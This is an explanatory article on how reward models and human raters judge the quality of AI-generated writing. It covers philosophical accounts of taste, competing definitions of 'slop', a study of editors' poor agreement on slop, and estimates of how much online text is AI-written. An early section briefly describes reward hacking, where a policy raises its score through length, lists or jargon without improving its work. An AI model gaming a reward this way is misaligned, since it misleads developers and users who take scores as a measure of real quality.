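# Taste and quality in AI-generated writing: how reward models tell good work from filler

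## What do quality, taste and slop mean?

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and the models behind chatbots are trained further to answer requests. In part of that further training, a person, or another model standing in for one, compares outputs and records which is better, and the training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the preferred ones. Judges can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but there is often no factual answer to which letter, story or page of advice is better, so the model's writing comes to depend on what the judges noticed and liked.

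Suppose someone asks how to keep a bunch of basil fresh for a week and gets two answers, each forty words long. The first is: "Trim the stems and stand them in a glass of water on the counter, with a plastic bag loosely over the leaves. Keep it out of the refrigerator, because the cold turns basil black. Change the water every two days." The second is: "Fresh basil is a wonderful herb, and storing it well makes all the difference. The key is to choose a method that suits your kitchen and your needs. With a little care, you can enjoy its flavor for much longer."

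Both answers are grammatical, polite and on topic. The first names a container, a place and an interval, and gives a reason for avoiding the refrigerator, any of which could be false. The second recommends nothing in particular, so it could hardly be false, and it would read just as well with "parsley" in place of "basil". Such text is filler because it adds length or polish but nothing the reader can use. A specific answer isn't necessarily good, though. If the first had recommended the freezer, following it would have harmed the basil more than following the second.

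### Training on text, then on judgements

Training starts with an enormous amount of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough rounds, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including spam. But it is still a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers usually correct this by training it on sample requests paired with good answers.

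Next, the model produces two or more answers to the same request, a person picks the better one, and the developer records the choice. A large collection of these records is called preference data. Training needs judgements on far more answers than anyone could pay people to read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on the preference data to predict which answers people would choose. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a score. The language model being trained to score well is called the policy. The reward model scores the policy's answers, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. When the preferences come from people, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

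A developer can also use an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). A similar tool, the generative reward model, writes its verdict as text, sometimes after written reasoning, whereas an ordinary reward model returns only a number.

The policy learns only from the score. If the people who chose between answers tended to pick longer ones, length will raise the score even when the extra sentences don't help anyone. Length, list format and jargon are surface features, which are properties that can raise a score without making the work better. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the intended quality. If a few typical forms score well on most requests, training may also narrow the policy's outputs towards those forms, which is called diversity loss.

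### A sum and a eulogy

A short program can check whether a model's answer to 17 times 24 is 408, and a developer can train the model on the result without asking anyone's opinion.

A eulogy for somebody's grandmother has no such key. A reader can check some things, such as her name, the number of grandchildren, and whether the speech fits any time limit, such as five minutes. But a eulogy can pass all these checks and still be poor, while two very good eulogies for the same woman might not share a sentence. Somebody has to judge, which takes taste, here meaning the ability to tell better work from worse where no fixed rule decides. People have long disagreed about whether this ability exists and what it consists of.

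### Three accounts of taste

David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) argues against the view that everyone's taste is equally right. On that view, a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about one poem and all be right, whereas only one of a thousand different opinions about a fact is true. Hume grants that this has become proverbial common sense, but points out that nobody holds to it when two works differ greatly in quality. He thinks someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would strike us much like someone who called a molehill as high as Teneriffe.

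Hume argues that beauty belongs to feeling, but that objects have qualities suited to producing the feeling, and some people detect those qualities better than others. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

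The key proves that the two men tasted something real, but it doesn't prove that a trace of leather makes wine worse, which Hume also needs to show. Filler raises the same problem. Anyone can check that a paragraph contains no information, but calling that a fault takes a further judgement. In a eulogy, for example, the family may want to hear a sentence that gives them no information.

Hume has no rule to offer, so his standard is the "joint verdict" of critics who have good sense and a delicate perception, are practised in the art, are used to comparing works, and are free of prejudice. The demand for practice is especially relevant to preference data. Hume warns that a first reading comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought", and that some florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls, so he would least trust a rater who reads each answer once, quickly. He admits that the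 question of how to find good critics is embarrassing, but replies that it is at least a question of fact, which people can argue over like any other.

Hume also says that some differences in taste are blameless, and that we look in vain for a standard to settle them. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One reader may like concision, while another likes a copious, ornamented style.

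A second tradition concerns how people can judge well without being able to say how they do it. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," wrote the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) in *Tacit Knowing*. A cyclist can keep her balance with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she does it. Most of us can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, but any description we gave would also fit millions of other people. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but have to see patients to learn to recognize it. Polanyi argues that in each case we rely on many small clues to attend to the whole they form, and that we tend to stop perceiving the whole when we focus on the clues. For example, if we repeat the word "table" twenty times while listening to its sound, it stops seeming to mean anything.

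Polanyi also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones. Raters may similarly give wrong written reasons for sound judgments.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides what Polanyi called tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of its language, and individuals draw on it by living there. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine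 can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, which he counts as collective. He expects that the first two kinds can in principle be explained, but that the collective kind can't, "as far as we can foresee". An editor's ability to spot filler is presumably a mixture of relational and collective knowledge. Some of it is advice she never wrote down, and some is a sense of what readers of a certain kind of magazine will tolerate this year.

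Polanyi's examples are hard to apply to taste. His doctor can be wrong because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. The examples show that people can track a fact without stating the signs they rely on, but it is unclear whether there is any such fact about how good a eulogy is. Taste may be only personal or social preference, with nothing further to be right about.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave the best-known social account of taste in *Distinction* (1984). He asked what conditions produce the consumers of culture and their tastes, and argued that preferences in art, like those in food or hairstyle, mark a person's social standing. In the book's conclusion, *Classes and Classifications*, he calls taste an acquired disposition that lets people recognise a thing without knowing the features that define it. This is nearly Polanyi's description, except that in Bourdieu's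 account people use the skill to recognise positions in a social order.

Ordinary opinion seems to lean the same way. In *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, Cova and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 2,000 people in 19 countries and found that most did not treat their own aesthetic judgements as valid for others. A critic might doubt that these answers settle the question, because people who say there is no disputing about taste still argue about it, and their behaviour may be better evidence than their stated view.

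These accounts have different implications for a developer. When two raters disagree about a pair of eulogies, Hume would say that one of them may simply be the worse judge, and that it is worth finding out which. Polanyi's work suggests keeping both verdicts and being wary of the raters' explanations for them. If taste is preference, neither rater is mistaken, and an average of their choices may describe a reader who doesn't exist. Probably no single account fits every case. The two answers about basil seem to differ in quality, like Milton and Ogilby, while two good eulogies, one plain and one ornate, seem more like Tacitus and Ovid, in that readers can reasonably prefer either.

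### What counts as slop

Slop is the popular word for bad machine-made content. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces it from soft mud in the 1700s to pig food and then to rubbish in general, and defines the new sense as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". This definition covers the content and how it was made, but not whether anyone wanted it.

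In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), the software developer Simon Willison defines slop mainly by what the sender did. He took up a comparison with spam from a post by the writer known as deepfates. Not all promotional email is spam, and not all AI-generated content is slop; the word fits what is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". He later shortened this to "unrequested and unreviewed". Macquarie Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2025 Shortlist* (2025) also considers quality, defining slop as low-quality content from generative AI, often with errors in it, that the user did not request.

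In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that any definition will cleanly separate slop from other work, but they list three features that typical slop shares. It has superficial competence, meaning it looks skillful but has little substance or intent behind it. It also takes far less effort to make than it would have without AI, and it suits mass production.

Applied to the same few texts, these definitions come apart.

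| Text | Merriam-Webster | Macquarie Dictionary | Willison | Kommers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basil filler, given to the person who asked | Slop | Not slop (requested) | Not slop (requested) | Close to typical |
| A sound AI-written report, sent unread to a colleague who never asked for one | Not slop (good quality) | Not slop (good quality) | Slop | Not typical (has substance) |
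| A crude AI cat video that a fan went looking for | Slop | Not slop (requested) | Not slop (requested) | Typical, and perhaps of value |
| Padding that a person wrote to attract search engines | Not slop (no AI) | Not slop (no AI) | Not slop (no AI) | Not slop (no AI) |

The last row would be different under Cambridge Dictionary's definition, which covers very low-quality internet content, "especially when" AI created it. Under that definition, human writing can be slop too. The blog post *What makes slop, slop?* also includes human writing, such as the articles people have long written for search engines.

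Willison's short definition of slop was too narrow even for his own use. In 2025, moderators of a Reddit debating forum learned that researchers at the University of Zurich had been posting AI-generated arguments there from dozens of accounts, some with invented life stories. Willison called this "grade A slop", though he noted that the researchers had reviewed the comments before posting them. Reviewed comments shouldn't count as slop under his short definition, but he was angry about the deception and used the word to condemn it.

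Kommers and colleagues defend slop, or at least defend taking it seriously. They question whether it is worthless, given that it keeps spreading, and offer an economic explanation. Every person would enjoy some content that nobody makes because the audience is too small to repay the cost. AI brings that cost close to zero, so the content gets made. They also argue from history. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg condemned kitsch as formulaic, mechanical and parasitic on real culture, and his examples included Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell. The songs are now called the "Great American Songbook", and Rockwell has a museum.

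The economic half of the defence explains why slop exists but doesn't show that it benefits the people who receive it. Kommers and colleagues themselves note that the same fall in cost helps employees turn out reports they don't believe in and dictators produce propaganda. The historical half relies on the work that survived. Rockwell's work lasted, but most of what hung beside it in 1939 did not, and Greenberg may have been right about nearly all of it. In Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, Deni Ellis Béchard tells a similar history, from penny chapbooks to the hack writers of Grub Street, Defoe and Swift among them, but adds that slop now costs almost nothing to make, while everybody else has to doubt and sort it. The defence does at least show that something can be slop by most definitions and still give somebody real pleasure.

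Ordinary users' posts also show that "slop" overlaps in meaning with "AI-written" and "bad" but is not a synonym for either. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", mostly about images and video. In 68 of them, people expressed enjoyment, and one poster praised a clip as "high-quality AI Slop". In 35, people complained about the content's origin, calling it generic or not human-made, and some objected only because a human hadn't made it. One admired the message of an AI-generated picture but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Most of the forums were devoted to slop or to the platforms where it spreads, so the counts are weak evidence about the public at large. The posts do show that some people use the word for things they like, and that some reject machine-made work that has no other visible fault.

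Most of these definitions are hard for a reward model to apply because it typically receives only a request and an answer. It has no information about how many copies exist or whether the sender read the text before passing it on. Superficial competence can be found in the text itself, and it is close to what filler means here. Experts interviewed by Shaib and colleagues divide it into the usefulness of the information, the quality of the information and the quality of the style. Part of Willison's complaint about unrequested content also applies, since the person who asked about basil didn't request the sentence about what a wonderful herb it is.

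## Do people agree on which text is filler?

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) is the most detailed study so far of whether people agree about slop. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked experts what the word meant, turned the answers into a list of faults, and paid professional editors to look for those faults in news articles and short answers.

The 19 experts worked in fields such as language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy, and 11 of them had come across the word "slop" in connection with AI. The researchers coded the experts' definitions by the kinds of fault they mentioned. Irrelevance was the most common, but it appeared in only nine responses, fewer than half. Factual errors and repetition appeared in seven each. One expert wouldn't call a rough first draft slop, and used the word only for published writing that wastes the reader's time.

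The researchers merged overlapping codes, leaving seven under three themes. Information utility covers density (how much information a text gives for its length) and relevance (whether the reader needed it). Information quality covers factuality and bias. Bias includes the lack of a point of view where one is needed, as in a film review that lists the budget and the star rating but includes no opinion. Style quality covers structure, coherence and tone. Structure covers repetition and formulaic writing. Tone is broader and includes wordiness, jargon and unnatural phrasing, such as "The earthen area that formerly held the puddle was now dry."

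### Three editors and 55 texts

Five copy-editors first tried out the codes on ten articles and ten answers, then met to compare results. Most of their disagreements were about terminology and how much to mark. Three of them then took part in the main study. Journalists wrote some of the articles, and models wrote others from the same headlines. The answers were models' replies to real search queries and averaged about 55 words. All three editors read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, and each read further texts alone.

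The editors read each text in full and judged whether it was slop. Then they highlighted the faulty passages and assigned codes to them. Under the instructions, AI authorship alone did not make a text slop, and an editor could mark minor faults in a text and still judge that it wasn't slop.

All three coded one passage as irrelevant. It begins "During the Roman Empire, physicians developed techniques to repair injured gladiators and soldiers" and moves on to Renaissance surgeons. The quoted sentence is fluent and specific, and it makes a claim that could be false, unlike the filler about basil. It is still filler if the article's readers had no use for Roman surgery.

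The editors often marked the same places. On average, about 65% to 80% of what one editor highlighted in the articles overlapped with another's highlights, depending on the pair. This measure can overstate agreement, however. One editor marked 12.6 passages per article and another only 3.7, and an editor who marks a lot will overlap with others by chance. The measure also counts as perfect overlap any case where neither editor marks anything. The researchers worked paragraph by paragraph on the articles, so unmarked paragraphs probably raised the figures. In translation, where annotators can check each sentence against the original, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap between human annotators of at most 0.51, on a stricter measure that reaches 1 only when the marks are identical.

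On whether a whole text was slop, the three editors hardly agreed at all.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two editors who tossed coins would give the same verdict on about half of the texts, so a raw percentage of matching verdicts makes agreement look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the share of texts on which the two verdicts match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each editor says "slop". If one editor calls a share p₁ of the texts slop and the other calls a share p₂ slop, then pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance gives 0, and a negative value means the editors matched less often than chance. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out the widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed, on which values up to 0.20 count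 as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair and up to 0.60 as moderate. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary.

For the three pairs of editors, kappa was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. On the news articles alone it ran from −0.15 to 0.29.

Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa looks poor here because the editors used the slop label on a minority of texts. A rare label does lower kappa. Suppose two editors read 100 texts and give matching verdicts on 94. If each calls 50 of the texts slop, we would expect 50 matches by chance, and kappa is 0.88. If each calls only five of them slop, we would expect about 90 matches by chance, because both editors nearly always say no, and kappa falls to 0.37. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the lower figure partly reflects real disagreement, since the editors in the second case agreed on only two of the eight texts that either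 of them called slop.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance, pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of texts that the two editors call slop. This estimate never exceeds one half and shrinks as the label becomes rarer. In the example with five slop texts each, AC1 is 0.93. Kappa and AC1 can differ just as much in real data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. Pairs of scientists agreed on 84.7% of the points, which gave a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. Those figures imply that about nine in ten individual verdicts fell in the same category.

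The editors' AC1 scores were not much higher than their low kappas, which suggests that rarity doesn't explain why the kappas were low. AC1 was 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21 across all the shared texts, and between 0.12 and 0.42 for news. Shaib and colleagues describe the news figures as fair to moderate, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying kappa's verbal scale to AC1.

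Slop was not a rare label either, since the editors gave it to a little over a third of the texts. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox starts when one outcome covers more than 60% of cases, and "not slop" just passes that mark. But with this split, two editors would match by chance about 54% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from an even split. AC1 implies that the editors agreed on between 50% and 57% of the texts, about as often as if they had each said "slop" at random a third of the time.

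### What the verdicts followed

The editors agreed better about some faults than others. AC1 for the news articles was as follows.

| Theme | Code | Typical fault | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information quality | Factuality | An invented or misleading claim | 0.76 |
| Information quality | Bias | A one-sided view, or no view where the text needs one | 0.67 |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition or formula | 0.51 |
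| Information utility | Density | Many words, little information | 0.45 |
| Style quality | Coherence | Sentences that don't follow from one another | 0.39 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Material the reader didn't need | 0.22 |
| Style quality | Tone | Wordy, unnatural or unsuitable language | 0.20 |

The researchers then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each kind of fault affected the odds of a slop verdict. All seven raised the odds, relevance the most, followed by density and tone. The editors agreed least on relevance and tone, which may be much of the reason their verdicts differed.

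In news, the significant predictors of the label were density, relevance, coherence, tone and bias. In the short answers, factuality and structure predicted it best. This makes sense because a 55-word answer has little room for padding, and someone who types a question into a search engine mostly needs the answer to be right.

Texts with more marked passages were also more likely to get the label, with a correlation of 0.63. But the editors gave their verdict first and were asked to highlight passages if they had answered yes, which would have produced some correlation anyway, so the result is weaker support for the list of faults than it seems.

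The editors also seem to have judged by different standards. On news, one editor's verdicts followed density, relevance, factuality and bias, another's followed only density, and the third's didn't reliably follow any of the coded qualities.

### Can software find slop?

Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the editors' verdicts automatically, starting with countable features of the text. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen text labeled slop above a randomly chosen text without the label, so 0.5 is guessing. Syntactic features, such as the frequency of each part of speech and how deeply clauses nest, did best. They reached 0.64 with one statistical method and 0.68 with another, which is better than guessing but far too weak for sorting texts. The researchers suggest that readers may react to syntax without being able to name what bothers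 them, which is consistent with Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge.

They then gave three language models the editors' full guide and asked whether each text was slop. Agreement with the editors was at chance, with a kappa of 0.01 for GPT-5, −0.01 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.03 for o3-mini. The models also called far fewer texts slop than the editors did. GPT-5 applied the label to 8% of the texts, and the other two applied it to even fewer. The editors agreed with 38% of GPT-5's slop labels, hardly more than if it had picked texts at random.

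These kappas are hard to interpret because the editors agreed with one another about as poorly. A model that copied one editor perfectly would still have scored close to zero against the other two. The models differed more clearly from the editors in their leniency and in their trouble finding the faulty passages, on which the editors agreed at least somewhat. Only 14% of the text that GPT-5 extracted fell within the editors' highlights, and it found 11% of what they had highlighted. Giving it up to five worked examples made almost no difference. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, reached 32% and 30% on the same two measures after training on such annotations.

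The researchers also tested a reward model for writing quality built by Chakrabarty and colleagues. In news, its scores correlated weakly with the slop label (0.25) and more strongly with the number of passages the editors had marked (0.48). A count of specific faults may be a more consistent measure than an overall verdict.

No one seems to have published a test of models newer than GPT-5 (2025) against these editors' verdicts. Newer models are much better at a related task, telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on prose at 55% for GPT-4o, 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The 2025 results on slop may therefore be badly out of date.

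However, success at identifying AI authorship doesn't automatically carry over to identifying slop. Shaib and colleagues took their news articles from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), where participants judged which articles an AI wrote. The majority vote of five people who often wrote with AI was wrong on one article out of 300, yet the copy-editors disagreed about slop in the same material. The comparison is imperfect, because Russell and colleagues had looked for people who were good at the task, and a majority vote hides individual errors. But authorship also has a right answer, which people can learn to spot from repeated exposure, whereas there is no established answer against which to check judgements of slop.

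AI detectors don't help to choose between two AI-written texts either. For *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) sent 18 texts from six models to the commercial detector Pangram, which rated every one 100% AI-generated. They also ranked 18 models by counting surface features such as excess length, repeated openings and stock phrases. They found no clear relation between this ranking and the votes of website visitors who picked the sloppier of two texts. The votes were too noisy to settle whether the two are related, because random voting on 18 equally sloppy models would have produced most of the spread in the vote-based ratings.

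*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had more success with research papers by measuring how their parts fit together. Its six measures include the share of sentences that largely repeat earlier sections and the share of citations that the text never relates to other work. In 390 pairs of papers on similar problems, the measures identified the AI-generated one 85.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, a detector that uses word probabilities. Every human-written paper in the pairs had been accepted at a leading venue, so the measures could be detecting either AI authorship or weaker research. There is some evidence that they detect quality, because among submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, papers with more of these faults tended to get lower ratings from reviewers, even in years before chatbots were common.

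### Why the editors disagreed

Slop may be a vague concept, as Kommers and colleagues suggest by describing typical cases instead of defining it. Li and Banks go further and make disagreement part of their definition, calling slop "audience-contested". If the concept is vague, the editors would agree about extreme cases and disagree about the ones in between, as people do about who counts as tall.

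Different thresholds for calling a text slop don't explain the editors' disagreement very well. If two editors ranked the texts in the same order but drew the line in different places, every text the more lenient one called slop would also be slop to the stricter one, and kappa would be positive. If one editor labeled 20% of the texts as slop and the other 50%, for example, kappa would be 0.4. The pair whose highlights overlapped most had a kappa of −0.12. Unless those two used the label at very different rates, they disagreed about which texts were worse.

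The editors may have had different purposes in mind. The short answers and the articles had different predictors, and a paragraph of background can help a newcomer while wasting a specialist's time. The instructions asked the editors to consider each text's purpose and audience, but apparently left them to imagine the reader. A study that named the reader could test whether agreement rises, though it might not rise far. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who judged long research answers by the same written criteria still weighed those criteria differently. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study such disagreement rather than treat it only as an error to remove from the data.

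The panel also had only three editors, which is too few to show how editors in general would divide, and one editor with unusual habits affects two of the three comparisons. With 55 shared texts, each kappa has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 in either direction, so the true value for the closest pair could be about 0.4. The results make strong agreement on the label unlikely for these three editors, but they don't rule it out for other groups of trained readers.

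A yes-or-no question about a single text may be a poor way to collect judgements of quality. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert judges chose the better of two texts, one written by a human and one by an AI. Their kappas for writing quality were between 0.41 and 0.67, though lay judges agreed much less. The texts in each pair may have differed more obviously than the editors' texts did, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, most preference data comes from choices between texts, so the editors' near-zero agreement on the word "slop" probably understates how much agreement a reward model can learn from.

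## How much low-quality generated text is there, and what does it cost?

Most headline figures about slop measure the share of text that people write with AI, not the share that is poor. A nurse who asks a chatbot to correct the English in her case report raises the first share and may lower the second. Researchers have measured AI use far more often than quality because AI use leaves statistical traces, whereas even trained copy-editors couldn't agree on which articles were slop.

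### Counting with detectors

An AI detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text, so the share of pages it flags isn't the share written with AI. If θ is the true share, s is the share of AI pages that the detector catches and f is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, the share it flags is

q = sθ + f(1 − θ), which gives θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones. If it flags 20% of a sample, about 23% of the sample is actually AI text. If the sample had no AI text at all, the detector would still flag 4.5% of it.

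In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They measured how often their detectors wrongly flagged human writing by testing them on pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text, and counting every flag as a mistake. Their main detector, a free model from the company Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. After correction, they estimate that about 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

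Pangram's paid detector is much more accurate and flagged only two of 20,100 old pages. But at the list price Desai and colleagues give, about $376 per thousand documents, running it on the whole sample would have cost nearly $2 million.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and free detector but flagged only 10% of English pages in July 2026. They didn't correct for detector errors, but doing so would raise the figure only to about 13%, given a catch rate of 72% and Pew's false-positive rate of about 1%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from choices about what to count. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and Pew seems to have used a stricter cut-off for flagging pages as AI-written, since its detector flagged far fewer of the old pages.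 Visokay and colleagues' range of 22.9% to 24.4% doesn't cover choices like these, so both estimates are less precise than they look.

Many web pages are also old, and the AI-generated share is higher among new ones. Pew flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which used the Internet Archive, also found 35% among websites that were new in mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles. It averages the results of three commercial detectors and estimates that about 50% of new English articles are mostly AI-generated, with almost no change since early 2025. Even if the share of new articles is steady, the share of all pages can rise as new pages are added. But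 a steady share fits less well with the finding by Visokay and colleagues that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year before 2025 to 8.1 since.

### Counting marker words

Another method estimates AI use across a whole body of writing without classifying individual texts. After ChatGPT's release, words such as "delves", "potential" and "these" became unusually common in scientific abstracts. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) fits a line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extends it to estimate how common the word would be if nobody used language models. "These" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with a projected 33%.

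Let β be the share of abstracts written with some AI help, p the share of unassisted abstracts that contain a given word, and m the share of assisted ones that do. The overall share is q = (1 − β)p + βm, so β = (q − p) / (m − p). Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't be more than 1, so β is at least (q − p) / (1 − p). For the word "these", this minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%.

Counting abstracts that contain a single marker word gives a weak minimum for the share that are AI-assisted, because many assisted abstracts don't contain that word. The researchers instead counted abstracts with at least one word from a long list. As the list grows, nearly every assisted abstract contains a marker word, and the minimum approaches the true share. But if the list grows too long, nearly every human abstract also contains one, and the estimate becomes unstable.

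The best list gave an estimate of 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers for December 2025. The group's earlier paper, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), used the simple gap between expected and observed word frequency. Its best-known result is that authors used AI for at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, a figure that *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) still cites. The newer method gives 31% for the same year.

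The 89% includes papers in which a model wrote or edited only a paragraph or two. In 2025 the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest, so much of this use is probably help with English. The method also assumes that people's own vocabulary hasn't changed, which gets less plausible each year as they pick up words that models use often or learn to avoid them. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that the assisted share reached 87% in the first half of 2026. It also shows that the marker words change, with "delve" falling since 2024 while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising.

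### Newspapers, press releases and books

The best baseline for news comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on 186,507 articles from 1,528 American newspapers and flagged 9.1% as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. They checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand, and only seven disclosed any AI use. The articles date from the summer of 2025, so the share is probably higher now.

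Press releases are among the few workplace documents that are public. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) attributed up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases to language models by late 2024 and suggested that growth had levelled off, but it has evidently continued. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that the share of releases on PR Newswire containing AI text rose from 22% in August 2025 to 48% in June 2026. Aerts wrote for Pangram, which sells the detector it used and has an interest in striking numbers. One marketing firm, HelloNation, issued 2,265 of the releases, and the detector rated 97% of them fully AI-generated.

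Estimates for books cover only small parts of the market. In 2025 Originality.ai, another detector company, scanned 558 new herbal-remedy titles on Amazon and judged 82% of them likely to be AI-written. That figure is weak evidence about novels or textbooks.

| Text | What counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All web pages | Any AI writing or editing | 24% | August 2026 | Visokay and colleagues |
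| English web pages | Significant signs of AI | 10% | July 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues |
| New English web articles | Mostly AI-generated | 50% | Early 2026 | Graphite |
| US newspaper articles | Partly or fully AI-generated | 9% | Summer 2025 | Russell and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers | Any AI help | 89% | December 2025 | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Press releases | Any AI text | 48% | June 2026 | Aerts |

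### How much of it is poor?

Dolezal and colleagues came closest to asking whether AI text has made the web worse. They took 33 monthly samples of new websites, from August 2022 to May 2025, and tested whether months with more AI text also had more of six feared faults. In those months, websites were more alike in meaning and more cheerful. The researchers found no significant correlation with the other four faults, which were factual errors, missing links to sources, uniform style and padding, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed in all six.

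These null results are weak evidence that there is no problem. With 33 data points, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The test for padding measured how much a file-compression program could shrink the text. Such programs exploit repeated strings of characters, so the test can miss padding that repeats almost nothing, like the empty answer about basil.

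Factual errors are easier to count than padding. In the newspaper audit, 41% of the fully AI-generated articles contained made-up claims, 8.2 times the rate for human-written ones. But only about 5% of all articles were fully AI-generated. At these rates, roughly 2% of all articles would be fully AI-generated and contain a made-up claim, while 4% to 5% would be human-written and contain one. Fully AI-generated articles were therefore too rare to account for most of the errors.

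*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) counts references to papers that don't exist. In 2025, four large collections of papers contained an estimated 146,932 more untraceable references than expected from earlier years. Few of the papers were mostly fabricated, but many otherwise ordinary ones contained a small share of false references, so a journal couldn't solve the problem by rejecting a few obvious fakes.

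How often readers see poor text also depends on where it appears. David Caswell, who builds AI products for newsrooms, predicts in the Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet* that slop will end up like spam, leaving a "vast underbelly of AI crap that very few people ever see". Visokay and colleagues offer some support, since they found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked websites and 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones. Graphite also reports that AI articles mostly don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. But *RAG Collapse* (2026) classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January, so chatbots may be leading readers to some AI text they would otherwise not see.

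### Cheap writing and expensive reading

Before language models, writing a plausible report took hours, so readers could take competent prose as a sign that someone had put in the time. A model can now produce such a report in seconds, but a careful reader needs as long as ever to check it.

Suppose an editor has 200 hours a year and needs two hours to judge a paper. She receives 100 papers, 20 of them good, and finds all 20. If submissions double and the proportion of good papers stays the same, she still has time for only 100, so she finds about 20 good papers and leaves about 20 unread. If all the extra papers are poor, she finds only about ten good ones and spends about 20 hours of reading on each one she finds, instead of ten.

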